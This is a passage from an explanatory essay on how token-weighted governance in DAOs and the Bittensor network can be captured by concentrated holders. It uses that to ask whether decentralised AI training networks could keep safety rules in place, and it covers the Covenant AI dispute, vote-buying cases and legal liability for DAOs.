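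Compound, a lending service, shows how buying votes legally can come close to a takeover. A group led by a large holder known as Humpy asked for 499,000 of Compound's COMP tokens to invest in a product the group controlled. Critics called this an attack, while the group said the investment would earn a return for holders. Two earlier versions of the proposal had failed, but the group needed only one to pass, so opponents had to turn out for every vote. The third passed with votes from only 6.8% of all COMP, and the tokens that made up the winning margin were worth about $2.3 million.

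The disputed UMA vote on Ukraine's minerals deal in March 2025 showed that concentrated holdings can also distort a question of fact.

### How few people decide

Turnout in token votes is usually low. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) reviews studies of DAOs and reports an average participation rate of about 6.3%, compared with 70% to 80% in traditional corporations. In one analysis, only 1% to 2% of eligible voters took part in the most recent votes.

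If 6.3% of the tokens in Dara's $100 million network normally vote, a buyer with slightly more than $6.3 million worth could outvote everyone else. A customer who expects to gain $10 million from a dangerous model could afford that many, especially if the tokens keep most of their value. But buying them might push up the price, and the threat might lead more opponents to vote. Requiring a quorum would not help much because the buyer's own votes would count towards it.

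Even among people who vote, a handful often decide. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Fritsch's team in which three voting accounts held more than half of the votes cast in most of the DAOs examined. *Slaying the Dragon* describes an analysis of 872 DAOs in which insiders, such as owners and developers, had enough votes on average to decide alone in 7.54% of them.

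Researchers often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the voters' shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

For five equal voters, the index is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. If one voter has 60% and four have 10% each, the index is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.4. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal voters with the same concentration, which is 2.5 in the second case. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) calculates the index for the 100 largest delegates in each DAO. It measures turnout separately, because voting power can be widely spread and still go unused.

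These figures are based on accounts, but one person can own many accounts, and different people can vote as a group. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure based on voting blocs instead. Ten accounts whose owners always want the same outcome add little to a DAO's decentralisation, whether they belong to one person or several.

Some safeguards against bad votes concentrate voting power further. Many DAOs require holders to register their tokens before voting, partly so that tokens in the treasury or still locked up for employees can't be used to vote. Pahari and colleagues found that in 32 of the 36 DAOs with this requirement, less than half of the eligible tokens were registered. At the domain-name service ENS, only 4.1% of all issued tokens were. The requirement also failed to exclude employees' locked tokens in five DAOs and treasury tokens in one.

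Whoever writes the ballot question also influences the vote. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* found that voting power tends to go to the option the question's writer chose, and tends to vary with each option's stance and position on the ballot.

### Stake on Bittensor

On Bittensor, stake has mattered mainly through scoring. The validators with the most stake could enforce or ignore a safety rule without a formal vote.

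Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, studied 121,567 wallets on all 64 of the network's subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. On the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. The average HHI, a measure of concentration, was about 0.14, roughly what it would be if seven holders had equal stakes. On more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of the wallets could together control a majority.

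Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI network, but they used public records that others can check. A large wallet may hold stake from many people who chose the same validator, although the validator still decides how to score contributors. The data end the day before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, so current concentration may differ.

Contributors' rewards also correlated more strongly with stake (0.5 to 0.8) than with performance scores (about 0.1 to 0.3). The scores are an imperfect guide to quality because they partly measure whether validators agree. Still, adding a safety score to such a system might not change contributors' pay much.

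Lui and Sun suggest counting each wallet's stake only up to the amount held by the 88th-percentile wallet. In their simulations, this made a majority harder to assemble. But a large holder could avoid the cap by splitting the stake among several wallets.

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

The most serious recent governance dispute on a training network involved Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B. The company ran three Bittensor subnets, one each for pre-training, computing power and fine-tuning. On April 9, 2026, its founder, Sam Dare, announced that it was leaving Bittensor.

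The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Dare accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the Triumvirate, the three people who approve network upgrades, of making changes whenever he chose, and of punishing Covenant AI. Steeves answered most of the specific accusations the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

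| Dare's allegation | Steeves's answer | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended the subnets' rewards | He had no power to do so, but had sold some of their tokens | Subnet 3 had itself withheld at least 95% of contributors' usual rewards after the main training run |
| He used large token sales as pressure | The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested | He acknowledges selling; another subnet's owner put the sales at about 5% of his holdings |
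| He took away Covenant AI's control of its chat channels | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting criticism | The blockchain doesn't record this |
| He shut down the company's infrastructure | He didn't know what this meant | The allegation is too vague to check |
| He controlled the Triumvirate | He didn't address this | Bittensor's documentation confirms that three keys control upgrades, but not that he controls all three |

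The first allegation and its denial may both be partly true. Bittensor sent new tokens to subnets according to the market for each subnet's own token, so a big sale could reduce a subnet's income. Steeves said he had no "privilege beyond what normal TAO holders have" (TAO is Bittensor's main token), but a founder with large holdings can do more damage by selling than an ordinary holder.

On the day of the announcement, a website called Tao Papers published what it said were internal documents and blockchain evidence. According to Unchained, the site claimed that 38 of 41 network upgrades since 2023 came from infrastructure that Steeves controlled, and that the other two members signed within minutes. Blockchain records can show the order and timing of signatures, but proving that Steeves ran the infrastructure takes other evidence. The quick signatures might only mean that the three had already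 agreed in private.

The records are clearer about Dare. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* describes two transfers within hours of the announcement, totalling about 37,200 TAO (roughly $10 million), from the sale of his subnet tokens. TAO fell from $338 to $285 in two hours, and the subnets' tokens lost an estimated $300 million. Many investors accused him of cashing out at their expense. The sale is a reason to question his motives, but it doesn't show that his criticism of the Triumvirate is wrong.

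Bittensor's documentation supports part of that criticism. In December 2024, *Governance* described how a Triumvirate of Opentensor Foundation employees proposed changes and a Senate of leading validators approved them. By July 2026, *Governance* stated that "There is no on-chain voting today". Bittensor's developers had removed the Senate, leaving three foundation keys in control of upgrades.

### What changed on Bittensor

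The network's main response to Covenant AI's departure was to let people compete for ownership of a subnet. Under the new system, which Arbos (2026), in *The V431 Upgrade*, explains, anyone can lock up a subnet's tokens and slowly build a score called conviction. If a challenger locks a quantity M permanently, the conviction after t days is about

M × (1 − e^(−t/43))

Under the current rule, which dates from August 2026 and is set out in Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026), a challenger takes over a subnet that is at least a year old if their conviction exceeds both 18% of its eligible tokens and the conviction of every rival. A challenger's conviction grows gradually after they lock tokens, so someone who locks 20% of the eligible tokens needs about 99 days to reach 18%. The owner's conviction counts in full immediately, so an attentive owner can block the challenge by locking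 more tokens.

Bittensor put the median cost of a takeover at 3,915 TAO, or about $1.15 million at the price TAO had recovered to on the night Covenant AI left. On 21 of the 88 eligible subnets, a challenger couldn't buy enough tokens in a single market purchase at any price. No challenger was ahead on any subnet at the time.

This is a mixed improvement for safety rules. Investors could replace an owner who abandoned a popular rule, but a rich customer could also replace an owner who enforced one. An owner can also drop a safety requirement without holding a vote, because the owner defines what the subnet pays for.

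The planned replacement for the Triumvirate's direct control has been slower to arrive. Work on it began before the dispute, according to TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input*. Under Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, only a selected group of up to 20 people can propose changes. Two of the three Triumvirate members must approve a proposal, and up to 32 leading validators and subnet owners then have one or two days to stop it. If all 32 seats are filled, cancelling takes 17 votes, and if none of them vote, the change goes ahead. Outsiders who might suffer from a dangerous model would have no seat at any stage.

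In his roadmap, Steeves promised this system for the summer of 2026, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. The system does not appear in Bittensor's *Releases*, which lists upgrades through October 2026 and several still to come.

According to TAO Daily's *TaoFlow Is Gone as Bittensor Ships Its Biggest Emission Mechanism Overhaul Yet*, a validator or the Triumvirate can now reduce the rewards of a subnet that fakes its work. The same tool could cut off a subnet that trained dangerous models, but it would also give the Triumvirate's three members much of the power that Dare accused Steeves of abusing.

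### Which defences have worked?

Beanstalk could have stopped its attacker by counting only tokens that people held before the proposal appeared. Many DAOs do this, which makes a loan taken out on voting day useless, though someone can still buy tokens in advance.

A delay before execution helps if somebody uses the time to respond. Compound's rules left about two days between the vote and the payment of the $24 million. During that time, Humpy agreed to drop the proposal in return for a plan to share some of Compound's income with token holders. At Synthetify, by contrast, the attacker's proposal was publicly visible until it passed in October 2023, and the largely inactive DAO lost about $230,000. Pahari and colleagues note that the attacker had simply acquired enough votes to send himself the treasury.

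Some DAOs also protect against last-minute voting. Angle, Origin and Frax extend the vote by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. Lido allows only votes against a proposal on the final day, so a large holder can't wait until the end and push it through.

An emergency council can act faster. In November 2021, a project called Mochi used its own newly issued digital dollars to buy influence over the trading service Curve. That influence would have directed more of Curve's rewards to Mochi. Curve's nine-member emergency group cut off Mochi's rewards before the next round of voting could increase them. On a training network, a similar group could halt payments to a dangerous run while others investigated.

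Pahari and colleagues found that a central authority can veto results in all 24 of the DAOs they studied that vote off the blockchain. The researchers conclude that vetoes improve security but "cripple the promise of decentralized governance".

Lido has tried giving its users a veto. Since 2025, people who have deposited ether through Lido have been able to delay a decision by its token holders if enough of them object, and to withdraw their money before the decision takes effect. This protects people whom a vote would harm, but only because they have deposits to withdraw. People at risk from a dangerous AI model would need somebody to represent them, and the network would have to choose the representative.

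Giving each person one vote would stop rich buyers from dominating if the network could tell people apart. In 2022, the blockchain Optimism removed about 17,000 accounts from a token giveaway because it believed they were Sybil identities. If 5,000 real people vote and a fake identity costs $20 to create, a majority would cost about $100,000. Strict identity checks would raise the price, but they would also end anonymous participation. DXdao instead issued votes that holders couldn't transfer, and its largest voter had only about 5% of them, according to Pahari and colleagues. A holder can still get around the transfer ban by selling the password to an account.

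The strongest defence is a rule that nobody can change. The attacker who took control of Tornado Cash's governance could not take the ether in its main pools, because nobody could alter the pools' contracts. A training network could also make its safety rule permanent, but then nobody could repair the filter when researchers found a gap.

A compromise would let holders tighten the rule immediately but make them wait, say, 90 days to loosen it, giving opponents time to organise or leave. Some changes would be hard to classify, because a new filter might catch more biology documents but fewer chemistry ones. The network could treat an update as stricter only if the new filter flagged everything the old one had flagged in a fixed set of test documents, though correcting false alarms in that set would then also take 90 days.

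### Who answers for a decision?

Anyone with the power to stop a bad vote also comes under pressure from people who want other things stopped. The first large DAO, called The DAO, raised about $150 million in ether in 2016. On June 17, an attacker exploited a flaw in its code and moved 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million, into an account that the code locked for 28 days. Ethereum's developers offered a change to the ledger that would let investors recover their money. In an informal poll weighted by ether holdings, 87% of the vote was in favour, but the voters held only about 5.5% of the total supply. Most of the network adopted the change on July 20. A minority refused and continued the old ledger as Ethereum Classic.

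The rescue worked, but it also showed that enough people acting together could reverse a supposedly permanent result. Validators on the Sui blockchain used the same power in May 2025, when they froze about $162 million stolen from the exchange Cetus and then voted to recover it. A training network could reverse payments for a dangerous model in this way, but it could not reverse the model's release.

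Courts and regulators take such powers into account. In 2017, the US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that The DAO's tokens were securities, partly because investors depended on curators who decided which proposals could go to a vote. In February 2023, the High Court in London ordered the operators of Oasis, a website for managing crypto deposits, to help recover about 120,000 ether linked to a theft. They could comply because they still had the power to change the contracts. The appeals court that ruled on Tornado Cash made a similar distinction, protecting only the contracts that nobody could alter.

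Handing control to token holders doesn't necessarily avoid legal responsibility. In 2021, the founders of the trading service bZx transferred control of it to what became Ooki DAO, and one of them told users that this would leave nobody who could comply with regulators' demands. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued the DAO anyway. In June 2023, a federal judge found that the DAO was an association that could be sued, fined it $643,542 and ordered its website to shut down. Nobody had appeared in court to defend the DAO, so the judge ruled without hearing opposing arguments.

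The commission had argued that holders became members of Ooki DAO by voting, and that members of such an association could be personally liable. If so, cautious holders would avoid voting, even against a dangerous proposal, and the lower turnout would make control cheaper to buy. In November 2024, another federal judge in California allowed a case against Lido to proceed on the theory that it was a general partnership, in which each partner can be liable for the whole group's debts. The judge also found it plausible that some of Lido's large investors were partners.

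Newer laws let DAOs limit this risk. Pahari and colleagues note that DAOs can register as legal entities in Wyoming, Vermont and the Cayman Islands. Since July 2024, Wyoming has also recognised decentralised nonprofit associations with at least 100 members. Such an association can own property and be sued, but its members are generally not liable for its debts. Token holders of Uniswap, one of the largest DAOs, voted in 2025 to form one.

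A training network that registered as an association would give regulators an organisation to hold to safety laws, and its members could vote for strict rules without risking their savings. But members who voted for weak rules would also be protected from the association's debts. If the association had $5 million and its model did $2 billion of damage, victims could recover at most 0.25% of their losses from it. A government could require such associations to carry insurance before training large models, which would give insurers a reason to care how members voted.
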